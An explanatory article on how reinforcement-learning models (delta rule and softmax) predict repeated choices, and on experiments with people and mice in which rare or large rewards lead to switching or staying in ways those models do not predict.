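# Human choices that reinforcement-learning models do not predict

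## What reinforcement-learning models predict about the next choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries an action, sees what reward follows, and becomes more or less inclined to take that action again. Computer scientists use the term for a family of algorithms that train machines this way. Psychologists and neuroscientists adopted the algorithms as models of people and other animals, and these models are now the usual way to describe how someone learns from wins and losses.

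Current reinforcement-learning models contain versions of two laws that Edward Thorndike proposed. Thorndike was an American psychologist who watched cats work their way out of puzzle boxes around 1900. His law of effect is that an animal repeats actions that led to good outcomes, and his law of exercise is that it repeats what it has done before, whatever the outcome.

*On Surprise, Change, and the Effect of Recent Outcomes* (Nevo and Erev, 2012) reported that surprisingly good payoffs made people less likely to repeat the choice that had just produced them. This seems to conflict with the law of effect, which says that people tend to repeat choices that are rewarded. Whether it is a problem for reinforcement-learning models depends on exactly what they predict and how much of the effect the usual adjustments to them could explain.

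### The repeated-choice experiment

Most of the evidence comes from bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A person chooses repeatedly among options and must learn their payoffs by trying them. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a simple teaching example with a thousand trials and two machines, one paying a point with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Researchers call these choices decisions from experience, to distinguish them from choices in which people first read a description of the gamble.

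After each choice, some experiments show only the obtained payoff, which is what the chosen option paid. Others also show the forgone payoff, which is what the other option would have paid. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes a task in which people chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, one that always paid 0 and one that was a gamble, and saw both payoffs every time. A player who sees both payoffs keeps learning about the gamble while she avoids it, but a player who sees only the obtained payoff does not.

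The simplest measure is the stay rate, the proportion of trials on which a person repeats the previous choice. Positive recency means that people choose an option more often right after it pays a high amount than right after it pays a low one, and negative recency is the reverse.

In ordinary bandit tasks, people tend to repeat a choice more often after a win than after a loss. In *Anterior insular cortex glutamate-glutamine (Glx) levels predict general psychopathology*, 52 people playing for gains repeated their previous choice on 84.5% of trials after a win and 79.3% after a loss. The difference is in the direction the law of effect requires, but it is small. Since people usually repeated their choice even after a loss, something besides the last payoff was leading them to stay.

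### Two rules: one for learning, one for choosing

The standard model has two parts. The learning part is the delta rule. Each option *a* has an estimated value Q(a), roughly what the person expects it to pay. After she chooses *a* and receives a reward r, the estimate changes:

Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The term in brackets, r − Q(a), is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. It is positive when the payoff is higher than expected and negative when it is lower. Its absolute value, |r − Q(a)|, is the surprise. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward r. At 0 the person learns nothing, and at 1 she expects the option to pay exactly what it last paid. If she sees both payoffs, modellers can apply the same update to the option she didn't choose, with the forgone payoff in place of r.

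Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972 to describe classical conditioning, in which, for example, a dog learns to expect food after a bell. In many papers it is still called the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Wilson and Collins class it among the models that began as a reasonable-looking way of handling information. It wasn't derived from a theory of what an ideal learner would do. The machine-learning version, Q-learning, has an extra term for the value of the situation the action leads to. Modellers drop this term for bandit tasks because the choice doesn't lead to a new situation.

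Multiplying out the bracket gives (1 − α)Q(a) + αr, a weighted average of the old estimate and the new reward. Applying the rule repeatedly produces what *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults* calls a recency-weighted estimate. With α = 0.3, the latest reward has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147, with each weight 0.7 times the previous one.

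The choosing part is usually the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / [sum over all options b of exp(βQ(b))]

P(a) is the probability of choosing *a* on the next trial, exp is the exponential function, and β, the "inverse temperature", controls how strictly choices follow the estimates. The person picks at random when β = 0, and the probability that she picks the option with the highest estimate approaches 1 as β grows without limit. With two options the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a) − Q(b)))), so only the difference between the two estimates matters.

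### Why a larger reward can only help

Put the two rules together and positive recency follows as a matter of algebra. Suppose a person has just chosen *a*, and hold everything else fixed while the reward varies. Each extra point of reward raises Q(a) by α. Each extra point of Q(a) raises the probability of choosing *a* again at a rate of βP(a)(1 − P(a)). So the probability of repeating the choice climbs with the reward at the rate

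αβP(a)(1 − P(a))

None of these factors can be negative, so a larger reward always makes repetition more likely, unless α or β is zero, in which case the reward makes no difference.

A gamble with a rare large gain shows how strong the prediction can be. A safe option always pays 0, while a risky option pays +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The risky option is slightly better, averaging +0.1 per trial. A simulated chooser starts with the correct estimates, Q(risky) = 0.1 and Q(safe) = 0, with α = 0.3 and β = 1. Before any new payoff, it chooses the risky option with probability 0.52.

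If the risky option pays +10, the prediction error is 9.9, the estimate rises by 2.97 to 3.07, and the probability of choosing that option again becomes about 0.96. If it pays −1 instead, the prediction error is −1.1, the estimate falls to −0.23, and the probability becomes about 0.44.

Those figures depend on the parameters. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 they become 0.55 and 0.50, a gap that a small experiment could easily miss. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence against the model. A reliable difference in the direction opposite to the predicted one would be stronger evidence, because no permitted values of α and β produce it.

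The models predict this ordering with everything else fixed. For this gamble, they also predict it on average when people arrive at each trial with different histories, as they do in real data. The computer draws each payoff independently of what came before, so people who have just received +10 held, on average, the same estimates beforehand as people who have just received −1. The comparison is harder to interpret in tasks with drifting payoffs, where high payoffs come in stretches and somebody who has just had one probably had a high estimate already.

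The model also makes a prediction about later trials. The pull of a +10 is strongest on the very next choice and then fades steadily. If four payoffs of −1 follow it, the estimate goes from 3.07 to 1.85, 0.99, 0.40 and −0.02, and the probability of choosing the risky option goes from 0.96 to 0.86, 0.73, 0.60 and 0.49. (This assumes that the chooser sees the risky payoff each time, by choosing the option or because the experiment shows forgone payoffs.)

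Forgone payoffs have the opposite effect from obtained payoffs. A chooser who took the safe 0 and then sees that the risky option would have paid +10 stays with the safe option with probability 0.04. If the risky option would have paid −1, that probability is 0.56.

The upward slope is an assumption that modellers wrote into the equations. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, by Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, partly tests it. The study collected choices from 862 people in a four-option bandit task and replaced the delta rule with a small neural network that could learn any relation between the old estimate, the reward and the new estimate. When trained to reproduce people's choices, the network learned a rule much like the original, in which the new estimate rose almost linearly with the reward. This supports the assumption in that task,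 but payoffs there drifted slowly between 1 and 100 points, with no rare jackpots, so a high payoff did mean that more were likely to follow.

### What the usual additions can and cannot change

Models with only two parameters rarely describe human choices well, so modellers have developed additional components. Most of these can't reverse the model's prediction about the next choice, which they would have to do to explain negative recency.

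Perseveration, the descendant of Thorndike's law of exercise, is a tendency to repeat the last action regardless of the reward. Eckstein and colleagues model it as a bonus κ (kappa) added to the last-chosen option just before the softmax step. κ can also be negative, which makes the person inclined to switch. Wilson and Collins use a "choice kernel", a running tally of how often the person has recently chosen each option. Either could explain why people stay so often after losing. But neither depends on the reward, so each shifts the stay rates after a win and after a loss in the same direction. In the worked example, κ = 0.5 gives stay rates of 0.97 after +10 and 0.57 after −1, and κ = −0.5 gives 0.93 and 0.33.

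On each trial, forgetting moves every estimate a fraction f of the way back to its starting value. This shrinks the effect of the last reward but doesn't reverse it. With f = 0.3 and a starting value of 0, the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.46. They would be equal only if forgetting were complete (f = 1).

Learning rates that vary are more interesting, since they let surprise into the model. In the version that Eckstein and colleagues tested, an adaptation of a rule by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, the learning rate for the next trial is a blend of the present rate and the present surprise:

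next α = w × |r − Q(a)| + (1 − w) × α

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the learning rate α itself changes. A big surprise makes the person learn faster, which is sensible if surprises are a sign that the world has changed. But the surprise on one trial changes only how much the next trial's payoff counts, and the person chooses before seeing that payoff. If surprise is measured as a share of the 11-point gap between the two risky payoffs and w = 0.5, a +10 raises α from 0.3 to 0.6. The estimate still rises to 3.07 and the next choice is still risky with probability 0.96, as in the plain model. If the following payoff is −1, the estimate falls to 0.63 instead of the plain model's 1.85, so the effect of the win fades sooner.

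Letting surprise act on the same trial doesn't help either, and neither does giving good and bad news separate learning rates, as some models do. The estimate for the risky option always lies between −1 and +10, so with any learning rate from 0 to 1, a payoff of +10 never lowers it and a payoff of −1 never raises it. Even a chooser who learned nothing from good news would repeat the risky choice more often after +10 (with probability 0.52) than after −1 (0.44).

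To get a reversal, the modeller has to change what the reward is worth or let it act by some route other than the learned value. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, take the first road. In their model surprise is unpleasant in itself, and the delta rule works on a reduced reward:

S = r − d × |r − Q(a)|

S is the subjective value of the payoff, and d sets how much surprise reduces it. The model was fitted to existing data from 16 people in a task with a risky option and from 163 people in a four-option task, and it beat the rival models tested in both. In the first dataset the estimates of d were reliably above zero, which is some evidence that surprising rewards count for less than their face value.

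For the +10/−1 gamble, however, the large gain has to end up worth less than the small loss. Surprise subtracts 9.9d from the large gain and 1.1d from the small loss, so this happens only when d exceeds 1.25. Sumiya and Katahira restricted d to between −1 and 1.

| Version of the model | Repeats risky after +10 | Repeats risky after −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule and softmax only | 0.96 | 0.44 |
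| Perseveration, κ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Perseveration, κ = −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Forgetting, f = 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| No learning from good news | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Surprise lowers worth, d = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Surprise lowers worth, d = 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Surprise lowers worth, d = 1.5 (outside the fitted range) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The last row does show negative recency, but it relies on a negative learning rate. Leaving aside a term that speeds up early learning, the formula for S amounts to a delta rule with a learning rate of α(1 − d) for pleasant surprises and α(1 + d) for unpleasant ones. When d is above 1, the rate for pleasant surprises is negative, so the better the payoff, the worse the person comes to think of the option. Wilson and Collins single out negative learning rates as hard to interpret and warn that nonsensical parameter values can mean the model lacks something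 important or that a different mental process is at work.

The other possibility is a perseveration bonus that shrinks after a surprising payoff. A +10 is much more surprising here than a −1, so the chooser might well leave after the win. The bonus would have to be more than 3.3 points smaller after the win than after the loss to outweigh what the delta rule has just added. The standard bonus can't do this because it is constant.

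### Why the models became standard

In the 1990s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded activity in monkeys' dopamine neurons that was close to the prediction error in the equations, r − Q(a). The cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably announced the juice, they responded to the cue instead, and their firing dipped when the announced juice failed to arrive. Later work, summarised in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025), found that prediction errors also account for activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine signal, and that disrupting the circuits between cortex and striatum impairs learning in the ways the theory predicts.

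This match between an equation and a cell largely explains why researchers habitually use the same few models, even for tasks very different from slot machines. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, people chose which familiar person to imagine, and the pleasantness of the imagined experience served as the reward. The paper compared the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the choice kernel, a combination of the two, a model with no learning, and "win-stay-lose-shift", under which a person mostly repeats a choice that was just rewarded and switches after one that wasn't. All the models that respond to reward predict positive recency.

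People sometimes conclude too much from the neural evidence. It suggests that the brain computes something like a prediction error, but it doesn't settle how the brain uses that quantity in the next choice. A person could register a large pleasant surprise and still choose a different option next time. Eckstein and colleagues also point to neural signals that were once thought to track learned values in a simple way but turned out to be markedly diverse.

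### Following the rule and earning the reward

A reinforcement-learning rule is a claim about how a person produces choices, and someone can follow such a rule without maximising reward. The worked gamble shows one way this can happen. The best policy there is to take the risky option every time, because it pays 0.1 more on average and past payoffs carry no information about the next one. The simulated chooser follows the delta rule faithfully but earns less on average than this policy would. Even with correct estimates, it takes the risky option barely more than half the time. In a long run of −1s, its estimate for that option falls towards −1 and its probability of choosing it falls towards 0.27.

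It works the other way round too. Imagine a button that never pays twice running. Somebody who leaves it after every win shows negative recency, breaks the prediction that the delta rule and softmax make, and earns more than a person who stays. So switching after a win doesn't show that a person is indifferent to reward, or even that she is bad at getting it. (Whether such a person still deserves the name of reinforcement learner is partly a question about the name.)

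In a less artificial case, Collins simulated a chooser with two processes, neither of them a reinforcement-learning rule in the usual sense. One is a fast, forgetful memory for recent outcomes. The other is a habit that grows stronger each time the chooser takes an action, whether or not the action is rewarded. Alone, the habit performs at chance on a two-option bandit task. But the memory produces enough early choices of the better option for the habit to form around it, and the two together choose much as a reinforcement learner would. An observer who saw only that the chooser had learned to prefer the better option could easily conclude that it used the delta rule, even though the habit ignores rewards.

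## Experiments on the choice that follows a rare large gain

The gamble in the worked example comes from an experiment by Nevo and Erev, in which 48 students chose repeatedly between a sure 0 and a risky option that yielded +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Each problem lasted 100 trials, and after every choice the students saw the payoff they received and the one they had forgone.

With any permitted parameter values, the delta rule and softmax predict that people will return to the risky option more often after +10 than after −1. Instead, the students repeated the risky choice 60% of the time after +10 and 79% of the time after −1. Leaving was about twice as common after the win (40%) as after the loss (21%), though staying was still the more common response to a win.

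Forgone payoffs had the effect that the model predicts. When students had taken the sure 0 and saw that the risky option would have paid +10, they switched to it on 23% of the next trials. When it would have paid −1, they switched on only 6%. So the students noticed the +10 and were drawn to the risky option when they had just missed it, and were put off only when they had just received it.

### The mirror problem and the fourfold pattern

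In the experiment's other problem, Nevo and Erev reversed the gamble. The risky option paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, while the safe option still paid a sure 0. Students who took the risky option repeated the choice 84% of the time after +1 and 69% of the time after −10, consistent with the law of effect. But students who took the safe option were more likely to switch to the risky one after seeing that it would have lost 10 points (31%) than after seeing that it would have gained 1 (21%).

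The two problems are easier to compare if all the figures are rates of switching:

| Choice just made | Rare payoff from the risky option | Switched after the rare payoff | Switched after the common payoff | What the delta rule predicts after the rare payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +10, obtained | 40% | 21% | Less switching |
| Safe | +10, forgone | 23% | 6% | More switching |
| Risky | −10, obtained | 31% | 16% | More switching |
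| Safe | −10, forgone | 31% | 21% | Less switching |

In every row, people switched more after the rare payoff than after the common one, by between 10 and 19 percentage points. The delta rule predicts this direction for a forgone gain and an obtained loss, but the opposite for an obtained gain and a forgone loss. Nevo and Erev concluded that surprise itself makes people switch, and built a model on that idea.

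The fourfold pattern also counts against the alternative explanation that people switch because of what they expect the gamble to pay next. People who had just received the +10 were more likely to leave the risky option, and people who had just missed it were more likely to switch to that option. If people thought another +10 was on the way, that would explain why the second group switched, but the first group should have stayed. If they committed the gambler's fallacy and thought another +10 had become less likely, that would explain why the first group left, but the second group should have stayed with the safe option.

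This argument isn't conclusive, because people who had just chosen the risky option may differ from people who had just chosen the safe one. Perhaps frequent gamblers and cautious people hold different beliefs. The experiment randomised the payoff but let the students choose the option, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

### How firm the first result is

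The comparison within a row is causal because the computer drew the payoff at random. The trials on which the risky option paid a student +10 did not differ beforehand, on average, from the trials on which it paid −1, so any systematic difference in the next choice must come from the payoff. Many studies of gambling don't support a causal conclusion, because people who win big outside the laboratory may have been betting differently all along.

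The problem is that students rarely received +10. The switching rates in the table imply that they took the risky option on roughly a quarter of trials. With 48 students, 100 trials each and a one-in-ten chance of +10 on each risky choice, that makes about 120 such gains in total, or two or three per student.

Ten students never received +10 after a risky choice. If every student had taken the risky option exactly 25 times, each would have had a chance of 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%, of never receiving it, and only three or four students would have been expected to miss it. So the students probably differed a good deal in how often they took the risky option, and most of the ten probably avoided it.

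This could distort an average taken over people, since these ten would count towards the stay rate after −1 but not the one after +10. The distortion would probably make the gap look smaller than it is, because people who avoid the risky option are likely to leave it quickly after a −1, which lowers the 79%. Pooling all the trials avoids the problem, because frequent gamblers then carry extra weight in both rates.

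A safer check is to compare each student's rate of repeating the risky choice after +10 with the same student's rate after −1. A sign test does this using only the direction of each difference, and it leaves out students whose two rates are equal. Of the 36 students remaining, 24 repeated the risky choice less often after +10 and 12 did so more often. If +10 and −1 had the same effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 3% of the time in the observed direction and about 7% of the time in either direction.

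The 7% figure is the better guide because a difference in the other direction, which the leading models predict, would also have counted as a finding. The result therefore narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. But the test is not very sensitive here, because a student who received a single +10 can only have a stay rate of 0% or 100% after it, so many of the individual differences are mostly noise. For the same reason, it is impossible to tell whether the 12 exceptions truly behave as the delta rule predicts.

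### What happened when researchers looked again

In Nevo and Erev's second experiment, which used 28 students and 12 problems, the effect was smaller. On average, people repeated their choice 84% of the time after obtaining a rare gain and 87% of the time after the common payoff, a gap of 3 percentage points compared with 19 in Experiment 1. They repeated their choice less often after the rare gain in five of seven problems. If a difference in either direction were equally likely, at least five of seven would go this way 23% of the time.

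On its own, this result would be weak evidence that large gains make people leave, and somewhat better evidence that they don't make people stay in the way the models predict. A delta-rule model could still account for this result if its learning rate and inverse temperature were both low, because it would then barely react to the last payoff. But it would also choose almost at random, so the modeller would need to add a strong perseveration bonus to raise its stay rate to 84%.

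The effect was absent in problems with equally likely payoffs. People showed positive recency in those problems, as they did in the ordinary bandit task described earlier. This is what one would expect if the rarity of the gain causes the switching, and it means that the departure from the models doesn't extend to all payoffs.

The closest study to a direct replication came much later. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, recruited 110 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and gave each of them one of four problems for 100 trials. Two of the problems were the gambles from Experiment 1, again with both payoffs shown, and at least 25 people played each.

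All four differences went in the same direction, with people switching options more often after the large outcome than after the small one. After an obtained +10, people repeated the risky choice 33% of the time, compared with 52% after −1, the same 19-point gap as in the original. After a forgone +10, 31% moved to the risky option, compared with 15% after a forgone −1. In the loss version, 33% left the risky option after −10 and 22% after +1, while 58% moved to it after a forgone −10 and 48% after a forgone +1.

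These people switched options much more than the students had, and most of them switched after +10. That might reflect the difference between an online sample and students in a laboratory, or the small bonus (£0.50, and the chance of winning it rose with the points earned).

The replication has two weaknesses. First, Horowitz and Plonsky give only percentages for this comparison, with no significance tests. People took the risky option on 28% of trials in the gain problem, so the 33% is based on about 70 to 100 occasions, several of them from the same person. Second, the two teams are connected, since Plonsky has often published with Erev and both work at the Technion in Haifa. A large replication by an unconnected laboratory, with the test fixed in advance, would be stronger evidence than either experiment.

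Horowitz and Plonsky ran the study to compare people with two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither model showed the human pattern of leaving the risky option after a large gain. Both chose that option at very high rates just after it had paid +10, and across the four problems they mostly chose whichever option had paid better on the previous trial.

In the study's other two problems, the larger payoff came half the time. In one, where an option paid 8 or 0, 97% of people chose it again after it paid 8 and 91% did after it paid nothing. In the other, where the option paid 9 or 0, 73% chose it again after it paid 9 and 63% did after it paid nothing. Positive recency returned in both problems, as it had in Nevo and Erev's problems with equally likely payoffs.

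### How pooling can hide the pattern

A researcher could conclude from the same data that people show ordinary positive recency, depending on whether the analysis separates people who took the gamble from those who only watched it.

In the gain problem in the 2025 data, people chose the risky option on 28% of trials and the safe one on 72%. The chance of choosing the risky option right after a +10, regardless of which option the person had just chosen, was therefore about 0.28 × 33% + 0.72 × 31%, or 32%. The same calculation gives about 25% after a −1. People chose the risky option more often after it paid well, even though those who had received the payoff tended to leave it, because people in the much larger group on the safe option switched to it. The loss problem shows the same pattern, with about 64% choosing the risky option after −10 and 69% after +1.

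An older experiment seems to contradict Nevo and Erev. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, asked 24 students to choose for 100 rounds between a certain loss of 3 points and a risky option that lost 20 with probability 0.15 and otherwise nothing. Students saw both payoffs. They showed clear positive recency, choosing the risky option 56% of the time after it had produced −20 and 77% of the time after it had produced 0. But this comparison pools students who had suffered the loss with students who had avoided it, so the fourfold pattern could still be present in the data.

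The timing of the losses also explains part of the 21-point gap. Barron and Yechiam gave everyone the same sequence of payoffs, and ten of its fifteen losses fell in the first 41 rounds, when students were choosing the risky option less often than they did later. In the second half, the gap was only 7 points (74% against 81%, p = 0.08). A follow-up with 40 students, 400 rounds and separate random payoffs for each person found a statistically reliable gap of 5 points over the last 200 rounds.

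In the second half of the first study, students also estimated after each choice how likely −20 was on the next round. Their average estimate was 18% just after a −20 and 28% after a 0. They were nonetheless somewhat less inclined to take the risk after a −20, so the stated probability alone doesn't explain the next choice. Still, students who gave higher estimates tended to gamble less than other students.

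Surprisingly bad payoffs do little on their own to distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that people will switch to another option after receiving one. In *Influence of surprise on reinforcement learning in younger and older adults*, people chose one option on 82.2% of the relevant trials before an unusually low payoff from it and on 70.1% afterwards. The drop was 17.6 points in older adults and 6.6 points in younger adults, for whom it was not statistically reliable. A delta-rule learner would also choose the option less often after such a payoff. The two accounts make opposing predictions only for obtained gains and forgone losses.

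### Rare rewards that make people and mice stay

An experiment from July 2026 suggests the opposite. In most gambles the rare prize is also the large one, so nobody can tell which property people are reacting to. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias*, separated the two by making every reward the same size.

Seventeen people heard one of four animal sounds on each trial and then pressed a left or right button. For the duck and the cat, the left button gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. For the canary and the frog, the probabilities were reversed. Rewards from the button more likely to give one were classed as common, and rewards from the other button as rare. People saw only the result of the button they pressed. The analysis covered the early stage of learning, when a person chose the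 better button less than 65% of the time.

Early on, when the same sound came up again, people were more likely to repeat their choice after a rare reward than after a common one. The delta rule predicts the reverse. A learner who keeps a separate estimate for each sound and button will usually have a higher estimate for the button that often gives a reward. After an identical reward, that estimate is still higher and the competing button's estimate is lower, so the learner should repeat the choice more often after a common reward. Sheng and colleagues simulated a Bayesian learner, a win-stay-lose-switch rule and two versions of Q-learning with a wide range of parameters, and none reproduced what people did.

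Surprise therefore seems to have made people more likely to stay with an option in this experiment, and more likely to leave it in Nevo and Erev's. The two results depart from the standard model in opposite directions.

The mouse version used two tones, with water as the reward and a three-second timeout as the punishment. Sheng and colleagues also varied the probability of the rare outcomes, which was 0.2 for nine mice, 0.1 for ten and 0.05 for five. All three groups preferred to repeat a rarely rewarded choice, and the preference was strongest in the 0.05 group.

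When the same tone came again straight away, mice at 0.2 and 0.1 repeated their choice about equally often after rare and common rewards, and only those at 0.05 repeated it more after rare ones. Oddly, when trials with the other tone came in between, the effect of a common reward faded but that of a rare reward grew, until in the median session mice repeated their choice every time. That last figure calls for some caution, because the rates at longer gaps must often be based on one or two trials. Sessions ran to 300–600 trials, so by a rough count, a mouse at 0.05 that was still guessing would have earned only about ten rare rewards in a session.

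The researchers also seriously considered a simpler explanation, in which the mouse ignores the tones and repeats whichever side was just rewarded. If such a mouse gets a rare reward on the right for tone A and tone B comes next, it goes right again and is usually rewarded, because right is the better side for B. It is still going right when A returns, which makes it look as if the rare reward had a lasting effect. After a common reward on the left for A, the same habit leads to a punishment on B, so the mouse has moved away from the left by the time A returns.

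Sheng and colleagues simulated a mouse with this habit. Its tendency to repeat a choice after a rare reward weakened with longer gaps, whereas the real animals' tendency grew, and it was much the same at every level of rarity. The simulated mouse also failed to show the effect at 0.05 when no other tone came in between. The habit is therefore a poor explanation of the whole result, although it might contribute at 0.2 and 0.1, where the effect needed a gap. It is less of a concern for people, because they were told to use the sounds and their choices showed that they did.

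The team also used light to silence the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that carries information about past choices. The difference between rare and common rewards disappeared when they silenced it on rare trials while the mouse heard the tone and chose, but not when they silenced it while the mouse received the outcome. This suggests that the effect in mice is real and has its own neural mechanism, but it does not show why people leave a gamble after a large win.

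### Jackpots and extreme outcomes

*When jackpot misleads* (He, Rich and colleagues, 2025) tested gains that were both rare and large. Thirty-two people played 14 blocks of 50 trials, choosing between two options and seeing both payoffs each time. The better option in a block averaged 36 points and the worse one 27. A jackpot option gave 360 points on 10% of trials if it was the better option, or 270 if it was the worse one, and nothing on the other trials. The other options gave moderate amounts on most or all trials.

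People chose jackpot options less than half the time, and about equally often whether they were the better or the worse option in the block. He and colleagues conclude that expected value made no difference to these choices, which slightly overstates the result. The difference between good and bad jackpots has a t-value of 2.3, which loses significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect size of 0.39 isn't negligible. Still, people's choices were far more sensitive to value for the other kinds of option.

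More surprisingly, people picked the better option less often when the worse one was a jackpot option than when it had steady payoffs. If they simply gave too little weight to rare rewards, they should have found a bad jackpot option easy to reject. The best of the eight reinforcement-learning models that He and colleagues compared included a fixed tendency to sample the jackpot option regardless of its learned value, and that tendency had more than half the weight in such choices.

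This may conflict less with the fourfold pattern than it first appears to. When both payoffs are shown, someone who has settled on the better, steady option sees a large forgone prize about every ten trials. In Nevo and Erev's data, a forgone +10 raised the rate of switching to the gamble from 6% to 23%. Each jackpot would lead some people to switch away from the better option, and a worse option with steady payoffs would do this less. Accuracy would then be lower even if people had no general liking for jackpots. This is still a guess, because He and colleagues analysed choice rates over whole blocks rather than the choice right after a jackpot, but their data could be used to test it.

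Another line of research finds that people give too much weight to extreme outcomes. It began with gambles that have no rare outcomes. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, asked students to choose between doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points and another gave 0 or 40 with equal probability. A second pair of doors took points away on the same terms. In experiments with 56 and then 27 people, students who learned the payoffs by opening doors gambled more for gains than for losses. Students in the larger experiment did the opposite when the researchers described the same gambles in words.

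Later work traced this to the best and worst outcomes in the setting. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026), one pair of doors offered a sure 20 or a gamble between 0 and 40, and another offered a sure 60 or a gamble between 40 and 80. Once the odds were even, each gamble had the same average as its sure alternative. The low-value gamble included the worst outcome in the game, 0, and the high-value gamble included the best, 80. By the end of the experiment, which began with 192 students, all three groups chose the high-value gamble more often than the low-value one, by 18 to 25 percentage points.

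A +10 that is the best outcome in its game might make people gamble more over the long run, but a long-run preference can differ from the choice right after a win. Somebody can remember a big win vividly, overestimate how often it comes, and still leave the option for a trial or two after getting it. The extreme outcomes in these experiments also came half the time by the end, whereas the +10 had a one-in-ten chance. In the 2025 data, people facing that +10 chose the gamble on only 28% of trials, even though it was the better option, so any extra weight the +10 had wasn't enough to make the gamble popular.

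The timing of an extreme outcome may also matter. In another experiment with 390 people, Ludvig and colleagues found that a door with very high and very low payoffs changed people's choices if it was there from the start, but not if it was introduced later. An early big win might therefore have a lasting effect that a later one does not. Some surveys of problem gamblers report early big wins, but some experiments have not found that these wins matter.

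### What could explain the conflict

The table sets out what each experiment compared. "Both" means that people saw the forgone payoff as well as the obtained one.

| Experiment | Who took part | Payoffs shown | Comparison | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and Erev, Experiment 1 | 48 students | Both | Next choice after an obtained +10 or −1 | Less repetition after +10 |
| Horowitz and Plonsky | At least 25 people per problem | Both | The same | Less repetition after +10 |
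| Barron and Yechiam, Study 1 | 24 students | Both | Next choice after −20 or 0, whichever option the person took | Less risk-taking after −20 |
| Sheng and colleagues, people | 17 people, 15 in the key analysis | Chosen only | Next trial with the same sound, after a rare or common reward of equal size | More repetition after the rare reward |
| Sheng and colleagues, mice | 24 mice | Chosen only | The same | More repetition after the rare reward, mostly after a gap |
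| He and colleagues | 32 people | Both | Blocks in which the worse option was a jackpot or a steady one | More mistakes against the jackpot |
| Ludvig and colleagues, Experiment 1a | 192 students, before exclusions | Chosen only | Gamble with the best outcome or with the worst | More gambling for the best |

Species can't fully explain the difference in results, because people and mice showed the same pattern in the 2026 study. A more fundamental difference is what the researchers compared. Nevo and Erev compared a large gain with a small loss from the same option, while Sheng and colleagues compared a reward with an identical reward from a different choice. The same person could leave a gamble more often after +10 than after −1 and also, in the sound task, return after a reward to a rarely rewarded button more often than to a frequently rewarded one. The two results are therefore compatible,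 but together they contradict any simple rule that surprise always makes people leave or always makes them stay.

The sounds probably matter a lot. Early in the sound task, a person doesn't yet know which button goes with the duck, so any reward is a clue. Returning to the rewarded button is a sensible guess, even if it is often wrong. In the +10 gamble, no cue signals the next win and the last payoff doesn't help predict the next one, so a player who has just received +10 has less reason to think she has discovered anything.

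Feedback might have the same effect. If people can see what the risky option would have paid, they can leave it after a win and still follow its payoffs. If they see only the payoff of the option they choose, they lose that information when they leave, which gives them a reason to stay. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, studied rare events in tasks with the second kind of feedback, but focused on a pattern that unfolds over many trials.

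Nevo and Erev measured the choice immediately after the +10, which had a probability of 0.1. In the mice, a reward with the same probability made no special difference when the same tone followed immediately. The effect appeared only after other trials had come in between. The mouse data therefore don't show that surprise at a reward this rare makes the animals stay on the next trial. The published comparison for people combines immediate repeats of a sound with repeats after a gap, so it can't show whether the same holds for them.

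Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't fully separate rarity from the size of the prediction error, and propose varying the size of the reward on both common and rare trials. An experiment would test most of these explanations at once if it used that design with and without showing forgone payoffs, and reported the next choice separately for people who received the rare reward and people who missed it.

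## Experiments on the trials after a rare outcome

To measure how a rare payoff affects choices beyond the next trial, researchers take every trial on which the gamble produced its rare payoff and count how often people chose the gamble one trial later, two trials later and so on, up to about twenty. They do the same for trials that produced the common payoff. The difference between the two rates at each delay is the remaining effect of the rare payoff.

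Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, found that the effect of a +10 on how often people choose the gamble falls for a few trials and then grows. They named this pattern the wavy recency effect. If a +10 taught people that the gamble is good, they should choose it more often afterwards, and the difference should shrink steadily over later trials.

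### The shape of the wave

Ido Erev and Ailie Marx illustrate the effect in *Humans as intuitive classifiers* with data from two experiments, with 48 and 80 participants. In both, people chose between a safe option and a gamble with a rare, extreme payoff. The rare payoff favours the gamble if it is a gain and the safe option if it is a loss. People made the favoured choice least often 3 trials after the rare payoff and most often 11 to 16 trials after it.

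People are least likely to gamble three trials after seeing a +10, and most likely to when more than ten trials have passed. The pattern reverses after a −10, when people are most likely to gamble three trials later and least likely to after more than ten.

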